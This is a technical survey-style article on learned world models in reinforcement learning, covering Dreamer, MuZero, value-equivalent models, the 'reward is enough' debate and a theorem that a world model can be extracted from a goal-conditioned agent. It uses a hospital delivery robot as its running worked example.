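# Learned world models for safety, explanation, fairness and causal analysis in agents, apart from the reward they maximise

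## What is a learned world model, and what does it mean to keep it apart from the reward?

A learned world model is a component of an artificial agent, or knowledge inside it, that predicts the results of the agent's actions. World models are used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers in that field have mostly valued them for helping agents earn reward, because an agent that can practise on its own predictions needs less real experience. But an engineer can also use a world model to search for states in which a robot breaks something, to explain why the robot turned left, or to ask whether a different applicant would have received the same decision. How well the model works for these purposes depends partly on how closely its designers tie it to the reward.

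### The agent, the reward and a hospital robot

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action $a$ while its environment is in state $s$, and the environment then moves to a new state $s'$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true probability of each next state, given the current state and action. At each step the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number, and training pushes it to accumulate as much reward as it can. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state, usually measured by reward but sometimes by something else, such as distance from failure.

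The dynamics of an environment do not depend on the reward, so two robots with opposite goals in the same building could use the same world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from a "controlled Markov process", which has states, actions and a transition function but no reward. They define a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function $P$ whose error stays within a bound $\epsilon$: $|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$.

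Suppose a hospital robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. It can take one of three routes, and the trip ends after one attempt.

| Route | Steps | Outcome | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet corridor | 2 | delivers with probability 0.8, otherwise falls | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 |
| Lift | 2 | delivers with probability 0.8, otherwise returns unharmed | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 |
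| Long way | 5 | always delivers | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The reward includes no penalty for a fall, so the corridor and the lift each give a return of 8 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. An agent that learned the whole distribution of returns, not just the average, still could not tell them apart. A risk-averse agent might prefer the long way and its certain 5, but it too would be indifferent between falling over and coming back in the lift.

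The designer could penalise falls, and here any penalty would make the lift the best choice. If the lift is out of service, the corridor's return becomes 6 minus a fifth of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 5 before the long way is better. To set the penalty, the designer has to foresee falls and weigh them against deliveries and steps. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward as it is and consult a prediction of where each route ends.

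A model-free agent, which trains without an explicit component that predicts the environment, could learn the three averages by trying the routes, without separately estimating the chance of falling. A model-based agent learns that the corridor leads to a fall one time in five and uses that probability to calculate the return. A model-free agent may still represent its environment implicitly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites reports of map-like representations inside model-free navigation agents that nobody designed to have them.

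### How a latent world model learns

A real hospital robot would receive camera images rather than labelled states, and predicting every future pixel takes a lot of computation. A latent world model instead compresses its observations into a latent state and predicts future latent states. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with the first such simulator for agents, in 2018. Their design used one network to compress images, a second to predict the next compressed state and a small controller to act on the result. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), PlaNet and then the Dreamer series developed this design into a recurrent state-space model, which combines a deterministic memory with a random component.

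Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third Dreamer. During training it works through recorded experience one time step after another:

1. A sequence model updates a running memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous code $z_{t-1}$ and the action the agent took.
2. An encoder takes the new image $x_t$, together with the memory, and produces a new code $z_t$.
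3. A dynamics predictor guesses the same code from the memory alone, without the image.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, which together make up the latent state, further networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues.

The model learns its dynamics by reducing the gap between the second step and the third. Training measures this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It moves the predictor towards the encoder's codes and, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. On its own, this process could make the codes perfectly predictable by having the encoder discard everything about the image. The reconstruction loss counteracts this, and training also ignores the divergence once it falls below a small threshold (one nat, about 1.44 bits), so that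 further training goes towards keeping information.

A camera lying on a corridor floor records a different picture from one standing by the lift door. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes the latent state of the hospital robot's world model to keep the two outcomes distinct, although both earn the same reward.

Once it has learned, the model can run without images. A rollout starts from the latent state of some recorded moment. The policy network, or actor, picks an action, the sequence model advances the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, and the reward and continuation predictors label the result. Dreamer repeats this for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, is a value function that estimates the return beyond that horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for each imagined step as

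$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the critic's estimate for the next state and the rollout's predictions for later steps. The actor then shifts towards actions whose imagined returns exceed the critic's estimate. Dreamer's critic learns a distribution of returns, but it would learn the same distribution for the corridor and the lift.

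Dreamer uses its world model to train a policy. When it acts in the real environment, it samples actions from that policy without using the model to look ahead. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this learning from imagination and distinguish it from planning, in which an optimiser queries the model before each decision. They warn that a policy trained in imagination can retain the model's biases even after it stops querying the model.

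### Where the Dreamer line stands

The third Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns in a different order. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train the world model to predict video, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They add a policy and a reward predictor only after this, and then run reinforcement learning inside the world model. The agent never plays the real game during training. In tests, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of hour-long episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and collected diamonds in 0.7%.

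A human player tested the quality of Dreamer 4's world model more directly by attempting 16 tasks inside its predictions, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to hallucinate large structures after a few blocks. Dreamer 4's context still covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time.

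By March 2026, *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) had called latent imagination the standard in model-based reinforcement learning, and variants keep appearing. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces one, Dreamer-CDP, which learns without reconstructing pixels because reconstruction can draw a model towards visual detail that is irrelevant to the task. Ignoring such detail is sensible for an agent that only has to score well. For a safety check, whether this is sensible depends on who decides what is irrelevant, because the hospital robot's reward does not distinguish a fall from a safe return.

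Hafner, the inventor of Dreamer, now heads Embo, a robotics company that announced a $110 million seed round on November 23, 2026 (Embo, 2026). Following the same pattern, the company plans to pretrain a model on internet video, finetune it on experience from humanoid robots and let it practise motor skills in imagined scenarios. The announcement includes no results.

### A model of what?

The term "world model" now covers models that do quite different jobs. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that one should ask what a model is a model of before asking which variables it predicts. They separate three cases. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, and a model of the agent predicts actions from observations. A model of the coupled system takes no inputs and predicts the stream of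 actions and observations that this agent produces in this environment.

Their example shows that a complete model of an environment can need far more states than a model of that environment coupled to a particular controller. A hidden bit is either 0 or 1. One action resets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. An agent that can leave the bit alone indefinitely can gather evidence without limit, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states, one for each possible degree of belief. If a simple controller never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, the coupled system needs only five states. A network trained on that controller's history could predict it perfectly with those five states and still be no use for predicting what happens when the bit is left alone for longer.

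In the hospital, too, if the robot has always taken the lift, a model can fit its trip log exactly and contain nothing about the wet corridor. Baltieri and colleagues' restricted model outputs a special symbol, "unsupported", when queried about an action the agent never takes. An ordinary neural network has no such symbol and produces a prediction anyway. Safety questions are often about actions an agent has not taken, so answering them requires a model of the environment and data that covers more than the actions one policy usually takes.

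A second ambiguity is whether a world model must predict the future. Some researchers use the term for a representation of the present state alone. Li and colleagues set out criteria for that sense, and explicitly do not require any ability to simulate actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. Richens and colleagues reserve the term for models that predict the effects of actions. The hospital robot needs a model of this kind to compare routes, because it must link taking the corridor to a one-in-five chance of a fall. A representation of the wet floor alone would not give it that prediction.

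Learning to predict video is not enough to close this gap. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a model of dynamics also needs experience linking the agent's own commands to the changes that follow. A modest amount may be enough. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of video but received the recorded actions for only 100 of them. On a scale where 0% is the accuracy with no action data and 100% is the accuracy with all of it, its predictions reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When the model received actions only from the game's ordinary world, it still reached about three quarters or more of the full accuracy in two other worlds, which it had seen only in video without actions.

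### Apart in training, in structure and in use

A designer can keep a world model apart from the reward in three ways, and a system may have one without the others.

A world model is kept apart from the reward in training when it learns from prediction and not from reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer's world model as task-agnostic, with the actor and critic adapting it to the task. This is only partly true of DreamerV3, because its world model includes the reward predictor, whose errors help shape the latent state. When its developers blocked either the learning signal from reward and value prediction or the signal from reconstruction on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Value-equivalent models are at the other extreme, since they are trained only to predict reward and value correctly and may merge states that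 differ in other ways.

Dreamer 4 comes closer to full separation because its first training phase uses no reward. The second phase continues training on video but adds a loss for predicting rewards and actions.

Reward can also influence a world model through the choice of training data. If the hospital robot's model were trained only on completed deliveries, it would put the chance of falling in the corridor at zero, even with no reward in its loss function. To train the policy, Dreamer 4's developers oversampled stretches of play in which the player accomplished a task, but they kept those stretches out of the extra training for the dynamics "to avoid optimistic generations".

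Separation in structure means that the model and the goals are different components, so a designer can change the goal without changing the predictions. Dreamer 4 uses a single large network for both but separates them by restricting the flow of information. The parts that carry the task can read everything else in the network, but nothing else can read them, so the current task cannot directly influence what the model predicts. Without that restriction, the model might predict that a robot told to make a delivery will succeed simply because robots given that task usually did. In the last phase, the developers freeze the network and train only the small policy and value components on top. Training the whole network brought only small additional benefits and took more computation. Wang and colleagues describe designs that instead share parameters between the model and the policy, or between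 the model and the part that scores behaviour. They note that shared representations and data can make these parts fail together.

Even when a model is a separate component, the reward can determine everything it learns, as with a value-equivalent model that has its own network.

Separation in use means that people use the model to answer questions about safety, explanation or fairness instead of adding those concerns to the reward. For the hospital robot, the model estimates that the probability of a fall is 0.2 on the corridor route and 0 on the other two. A rule outside the reward can then exclude the corridor, so the robot takes the lift and still has an expected return of 6. Some questions, notably those about what would have happened in a past case, require a causal model rather than prediction alone.

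*DreamTest* (2026) keeps a Dreamer-style world model separate from the agent's reward. Given a candidate configuration of the environment, the model imitates a trained agent's actions and predicts whether the episode will end in failure. Testers can then look for dangerous configurations without running each one for real or changing the agent's reward. Because *DreamTest* models the agent along with the environment, it is better suited to predicting whether that agent will fail in a given configuration than to predicting what a different action would have done.

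Separation in use depends on the other two kinds. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If training has merged the representations of the robot that fell and the one that came back in the lift, the model can't be used to answer the question about falls.

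## Does training on reward alone produce a world model fit for other uses?

If an agent had to understand its whole environment to earn reward, designers would not need to train a world model on anything else. The agent would learn the model along with its policy, and people could then use the model to predict falls or explain a route. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known argument for a similar view, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge, serve the maximisation of reward.

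### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

The argument has four steps:

1. A scalar reward can express a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.
2. In a rich environment, an agent cannot earn much reward without abilities such as perception, memory and planning. Any behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities.
3. Such an environment contains far more to know than an agent can store. An early human might have had to face polar bears or lions, depending on where they were born. An agent therefore has to learn the particular knowledge that its own experience calls for.
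4. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its reward will eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly demands. Silver and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not guarantee how quickly it would happen.

"Reward is Enough" defines knowledge as any information inside the agent, including whatever it uses to predict reward or features of future observations, so a world model would count. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program rewarded only at the end of each board game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

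Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it may need to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand how waves and tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and perhaps build a corporation to collect more.

But the pebble collector learns about tides because tides move pebbles. The argument is no reason to expect it to learn about things that don't change the pebble count, such as whether its digging destroys birds' nests. If anything, the premise about limited storage suggests it won't, because an agent that can't store everything gets more reward by storing what affects that reward.

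Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from experience other than reward, and they mention model-based agents that predict observations to plan. Dreamer is therefore consistent with their hypothesis, even though its world model learns mostly by reconstructing images. Training on reward alone is a stricter case than the one they defend, but only that case would make a separately trained world model unnecessary.

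### Trade-offs that a single number loses

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that maximising a scalar reward can produce knowledge and learning, but they object to compressing several objectives into one number.

Suppose a hospital scores its robot each night out of 10 for deliveries and for quiet. A fast, noisy policy scores 10 and 0, standing still scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If the reward puts weight $w$ on deliveries and $1-w$ on quiet, the three policies earn $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever the weight, either the noisy policy or the motionless one earns at least 5, so the compromise never earns the most. It lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, which is the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Alternating between the extremes would average 5 on each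 objective, but the robot would score 0 on either deliveries or quiet every night.

A lexicographic ordering causes a different problem. The hospital might want the robot to minimise the chance of a fall first and consider deliveries only to break ties. A large enough penalty for falling achieves this with the three routes in the earlier example, but no penalty does when the risk can vary continuously, because one more delivery will always outweigh a small enough reduction in risk.

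Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a single objective explains itself poorly. After an accident, it can report little more than the state it perceived and that "its chosen action maximised its reward". An agent with separate objectives could report how it had traded one against another and what a different trade-off would have led to. It could also learn policies for several possible priorities in advance and switch when people's priorities change. They also note that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an agent told to make paperclips uses all available resources to make them.

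Their remedy is a vector-valued reward, which gives the agent a separate number for each objective. The hospital robot might receive counts of deliveries, steps and falls. The corridor and the lift would both have expected counts of 0.8 deliveries and 2 steps, but the corridor would have 0.2 expected falls and the lift 0, so the agent could tell the routes apart.

This proposal differs from a separate world model because the designer still has to think of falls and give them a component. If the robot sometimes blocks a fire door and no component counts blocked doors, the vector is the same whether the door is blocked or clear. A world model that predicts camera images may capture the blocked door without anyone having listed it, but it doesn't show whether a blocked door is bad. A designer could use both the vector and a world model.

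Vamplew and colleagues concede in their reply that reward can produce knowledge, but they do not establish which knowledge it produces. Research on value equivalence answers this question more precisely.

### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Most model-based agents learn to predict the next state and then plan with those predictions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that this wastes capacity, and that an agent with a small network should use it to model the parts of the environment that affect its plans.

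Their definition uses the Bellman operator, the calculation by which a planner updates its estimate of how good a state is:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, the environment moves to the next state $S'$, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. In experiments on small navigation and control tasks, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had limited capacity.

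For the hospital robot, we can treat each trip as one action with an expected reward of 6 for either short route. The updates are then

$$\text{corridor: } 6 + \gamma\left(0.8\,v(\text{delivered}) + 0.2\,v(\text{fallen})\right)$$

$$\text{lift: } 6 + \gamma\left(0.8\,v(\text{delivered}) + 0.2\,v(\text{returned})\right)$$

The trip ends after one attempt, so no further reward follows and all three endings have a true value of 0. Both updates come to 6. A model that merged the endings into a single state called "trip over" would get every value right, as would a model that predicted a harmless return after every failed trip through the wet corridor. A safety rule that uses the probability of a fall could not get it from the first model, which has no state for a fall, and would get zero from the second.

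The accurate model is also value equivalent, so training on value need not remove the fall from the model. But the training objective doesn't favour the accurate model over other value-equivalent models, and a network with too little capacity can save some by merging states that have the same value.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show in *Proper Value Equivalence* that this freedom remains even when the model must give the correct value for every possible policy under the reward. They prove that if the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and only $x$ affects value, the model may give $y$ arbitrary dynamics. They also prove that the best policy in any model that values every policy correctly is also best in the real environment. An agent that only has to earn reward therefore doesn't need accurate dynamics for $y$, which they describe as superfluous, like the background of an image. In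 the hospital, though, $y$ could be whether the robot is upright or on the floor.

### MuZero's model away from its own policy

MuZero, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020, is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. It reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari games. One network turns the current observation into a latent state. A second predicts the reward and the next latent state that follow from a given latent state and action. A third predicts the value of a latent state and which actions the agent is likely to choose there.

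To train these networks, MuZero runs its model forward through the actions from a stretch of recorded play. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with a later estimate, and the predicted action probabilities with the results of its own search. It never compares a predicted latent state with the agent's next observation. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in its values.

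That does not guarantee a small error. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each learned model's predicted rewards with those from the true environment. When the agent followed its own policy, errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training.

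He et al. then ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to take it. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues tested how this affected planning by removing MuZero's policy prior, which steers its search towards actions the agent already favours. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, but it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, where the model was more accurate. They speculate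 that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it discover new plans.

These errors were in reward and value, the quantities MuZero trains on. A safety check on an action the agent rarely takes would use the model where it is least reliable, and would need it to predict outcomes that training never required it to represent. Models trained to predict observations can also become less accurate away from their training data. He et al. suspect that models trained on richer signals would generalise better when data is scarce, but did not test this. They also warn against extending their results to agents such as EfficientZero, which add other losses to MuZero's.

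### Wear and fouling in a simulated engine

Researchers need an environment whose true state they know to test directly what reward leaves out of a representation. In 2026, *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* used TurboSens, a simulated turbofan engine, for this purpose. The engine wears slowly, while dust and deposits build up on its components. This fouling masks the wear until the agent's maintenance clears it. The agent can't observe the wear or the fouling directly. It receives only noisy sensor readings, which also depend on the engine's operating conditions.

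The study compared two encoders. One was trained on reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common model-free algorithm. The other used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the representation of one part of its data from another and needs no reward. The researchers then probed each encoder's internal representation to test how well they could recover the engine's true wear and fouling from it.

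PPO's encoder tracked the fouling, because the policy had to react to it, but discarded the underlying wear. JEPA recovered the wear better but was insensitive to fouling. An engineer who wanted to know how worn the engine was would get a poor estimate from the reward-trained encoder, however well its policy scheduled maintenance. Predictive encoders can also lose important information, since JEPA lost the fouling, which mattered for control, and others lose information about hazards.

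The study got its best results by training the encoder with JEPA, freezing it, and then training a policy on top with PPO. This matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and improved the recovery of wear, and the same encoder could serve other tasks. The policy's success is slightly puzzling because the encoder was insensitive to fouling. Perhaps the encoder retained enough information about fouling for the policy to use, or perhaps the default reward depended on fouling less than PPO's own representation suggests.

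Campese and Moschitti, in *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, successfully used the same sequence in the video game *Pokémon Red*. Starting from 48 positions it had not met in training, an agent with a frozen JEPA encoder earned 2 to 8 times the cumulative reward of the alternatives, one of which kept adjusting the whole encoder during reinforcement learning. This is evidence that freezing an encoder need not reduce reward, but it does not show how much of the game's true state the encoder retained.

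Evidence from robotics is more mixed. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) measured how much information agents' representations carried about the true state of the objects they handled. On Baoding, a task named after the balls people rotate in one hand, an agent that also learned to predict what happens next captured nearly three times as much information as plain PPO. On a ball-bouncing task, plain PPO scored highest. The study attributes this to PPO's tendency to trap the ball, which made the motion so repetitive that it inflated the measure.

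### Would a richer reward force the missing distinctions?

A defender of training on reward alone could reply that the hospital example is too small, because real robots work whole shifts and a robot that falls can't make later deliveries. Suppose the robot can make a second trip worth 6 unless it has fallen. Ignoring discounting, taking the corridor first is now worth 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8, and taking the lift first is worth 6 + 6 = 12. The fallen state has value 0 and a harmless return has value 6, so a value-equivalent model can no longer merge them.

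This reply works for harms that reduce the agent's reward, but a model trained on reward alone distinguishes them only by how much they reduce it. If a flat battery and a fall both make the robot miss its second trip, the model may treat them as the same. If the robot knocks a patient over and carries on with its deliveries, the model may treat that as an uneventful trip. The hospital could switch off any robot that injures someone, but only injuries that staff noticed would then affect reward. Training would therefore teach the model to distinguish noticed injuries from unnoticed ones, but not to distinguish unnoticed injuries from no injury at all.

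Another option is to train on many rewards. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the designer adds policies and functions. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the model already has the rewards right, only the true dynamics remain once there is a policy for each action and as many linearly independent functions as there are states. The one-trip example has four states, including the start. A single reward produces only value functions that are zero at all three endings. These are all multiples of one another, so adding more policies does not help. Four independent functions would determine the model, and at least one of them would have to assign different values to a fall and a harmless return.

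The designer need not single out falls, because functions chosen at random would usually be independent. However, they would have to be functions of the true state, including whether the robot is lying on the floor. Training on enough of them amounts to predicting the next state, and a robot with a camera has far too many possible states for this to be practical. Richens and colleagues study behaviour instead, and prove theorems about agents that can achieve many different goals.

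An agent may fail to learn a distinction even when its reward depends on it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with small hidden machines called finite automata. In each episode, the agent sees a string of symbols. It chooses about half of them, and the environment picks the rest at random. Each symbol determines the automaton's next state, which the agent cannot see, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the final state is an accepting one. In the parity task, for example, the full string must contain an even number of 1s.

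Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate for each automaton and divide the agent's success rate by it. He also trained a linear probe to read the automaton's true state from the agent's network. When he trained the network on the correct answers, it tracked the state perfectly, so it was able to represent it.

A simple reinforcement learning algorithm scored 0.66 on parity, where random play scores 0.67, and the probe predicted the state no better than chance. Five times as much training did not help. On a task that required counting in threes, the same extra training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's margin over always guessing the most common state rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. PPO did better overall, but it learned less from reward as the number of counter states grew. With two or three states, it reached most of the probe margin of an agent that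 also trained on the true state, but with eleven states it reached about a third.

Allchin found a warning sign that a designer can check before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track of the entire history. The agent failed the probe on 86 of 103 such automata, and most of these agents also earned little reward. Agents that earned high reward had usually learned the state it depended on, which gives Silver and colleagues some support. The tasks favoured their view, though, because the hidden state always determined the reward, whereas the hospital robot's fall has no such connection to its reward.

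More informative observations helped the agent learn the state. On a five-state counter, PPO's probe margin was 14 points when it saw only the ordinary symbols and trained on reward alone. Allchin then added a signal that revealed the true state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The margin rose to 38 points when PPO trained on reward alone and to 47 when it also had to predict the signal. The prediction task raised the score only slightly on episodes of ordinary length, from 0.90 to 0.93, but from 0.61 to 0.80 on much longer ones.

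A richer reward produced about the same probe margin as training on the true state. When Allchin rewarded the agent at every step for moving to a state with a better chance of success, the margin reached 30 points on parity and 35 on counting in threes. To calculate that reward, he needed to know the automaton's true state at every step.

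## Must a capable agent contain a world model, and can it be read out?

An agent that earns one fixed reward can do well with a model that treats a fall and a harmless return as the same outcome, but an agent that has to carry out many different instructions in the same building can leave out less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent does not need a model, because it can keep consulting the world itself. But Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have one. Its policy contains an approximation of the transition function, which an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices.

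The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which people often cite for the same conclusion, is weaker than its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, and Conant and Ashby counted that policy as the model. Richens and colleagues point out that even a policy that takes the same action in every state, and predicts nothing, meets this description.

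### The 2025 theorem

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers environments with finitely many states, all observable by the agent, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes environments where harm is permanent. The hospital robot's environment meets it only if someone picks the robot up after each fall and puts it back to work.

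The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes in the history and a goal and returns an action. It is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which names states to reach or actions to take now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". A goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

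The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could have, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 45% of the time. Given such an agent with $n > 1$, its policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with

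$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the one-in-five chance of falling in the wet corridor, with $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.32/200} = 0.04$, so the estimate lies between 0.16 and 0.24. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may achieve as little as a tenth of what is possible, has a bound of 0.13 at the same depth. Quadrupling the depth of the goals roughly halves the bound in both cases.

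The bound is less informative for rare events. If the robot fell once in a thousand trips, the bound at depth 201 would be about 0.003, three times the true probability, so the policy could treat a fall as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true probability would take goals of depth 200,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents, or those with limited horizons, need not learn low-probability transitions. This is a serious gap for safety because the worst outcomes are often rare.

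### Recovering a probability from either-or goals

The proof is also an algorithm. To estimate how often the corridor causes a fall, it goes through these steps:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It must go down the corridor ten times and either fall at most $r$ times or fall more than $r$ times. Its first action, say turning left or right before it sets off, commits it to one of them.
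2. Start with $r = 0$, record the agent's choice, then raise $r$ by one and ask again.
3. Find the value of $r$ at which the agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$", and divide it by the number of attempts.

With a true probability of 0.2, the chances of success are as follows.

| $r$ | At most $r$ falls | More than $r$ falls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | more than 0 |
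| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most 2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | at most 3 |

An optimal agent switches at 2, which gives an estimate of 2/10. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error bound depends on $\delta$. A robot that treated falls as impossible would choose "at most" from the start. At $r = 0$ it would succeed 11% of the time when 89% was possible, a failure rate of 0.88.

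Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening choice takes one, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21, and a goal with depth 201 has 100 attempts. The bound of 0.04 equals the standard error an engineer would get by sending the robot down the corridor 100 times and counting the falls.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, using longer recordings to make the agents more competent. For each level of training, they found the greatest goal depth $n$ at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%, and extracted a model with a simplified version of the algorithm. As $n$ grew, the model's average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the theorem. The method worked in this small environment even though the theorem guarantees nothing for these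 agents, which failed entirely on some goals at every depth ($\delta = 1$).

A world model cannot be read out from the policy of an agent that has only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to produce the right state with its first action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities. To reach the lift in one step, the robot has to pick the action most likely to get it there, but it does not need the probability itself. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off by comparing the temperature with a set point and predicts nothing.

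### What the goals in the proof test

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to some depth, but the proof relies on much less than skill in getting around the world. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is strange because an agent that can't tell states apart, such as a blind robot, can hardly find its way to a corridor.

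But the robot doesn't have to search for the corridor. There is no time limit, so random movement will take it there sooner or later, and each time it enters, it falls with probability 0.2 regardless of what it can see. The only decision that matters is its first, between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$". Cifuentes writes that the agent must understand only "the arithmetic to decide which goal is more likely to be achieved" under random movement.

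This makes the theorem less surprising. An agent that can always tell whether more than $r$ falls are more likely than not has something close to a table of fall probabilities, and the algorithm recovers those probabilities. The conclusion holds for any agent that is competent at all the goals, since they include the either-or goals. The proof does not show that an agent must learn any particular probability to steer around obstacles or make deliveries, and the hospital robot is never asked to bet on how often it will fall.

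The extension also depends on how the goals are defined. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true states, so a robot can achieve one without any sign that it has. If goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would need no model in a world where every state looks the same. The result might also fail to hold if slowness were penalised, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

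Cifuentes's other extension covers agents that choose their actions partly at random, provided that their failure rate $\delta$ is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could choose at random for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing randomness makes the bound looser than in the original theorem. With 100 attempts and $P = 0.2$, it rises from 0.04 to 0.06 for an optimal agent and from 0.05 to 0.10 for one with $\delta = 0.4$.

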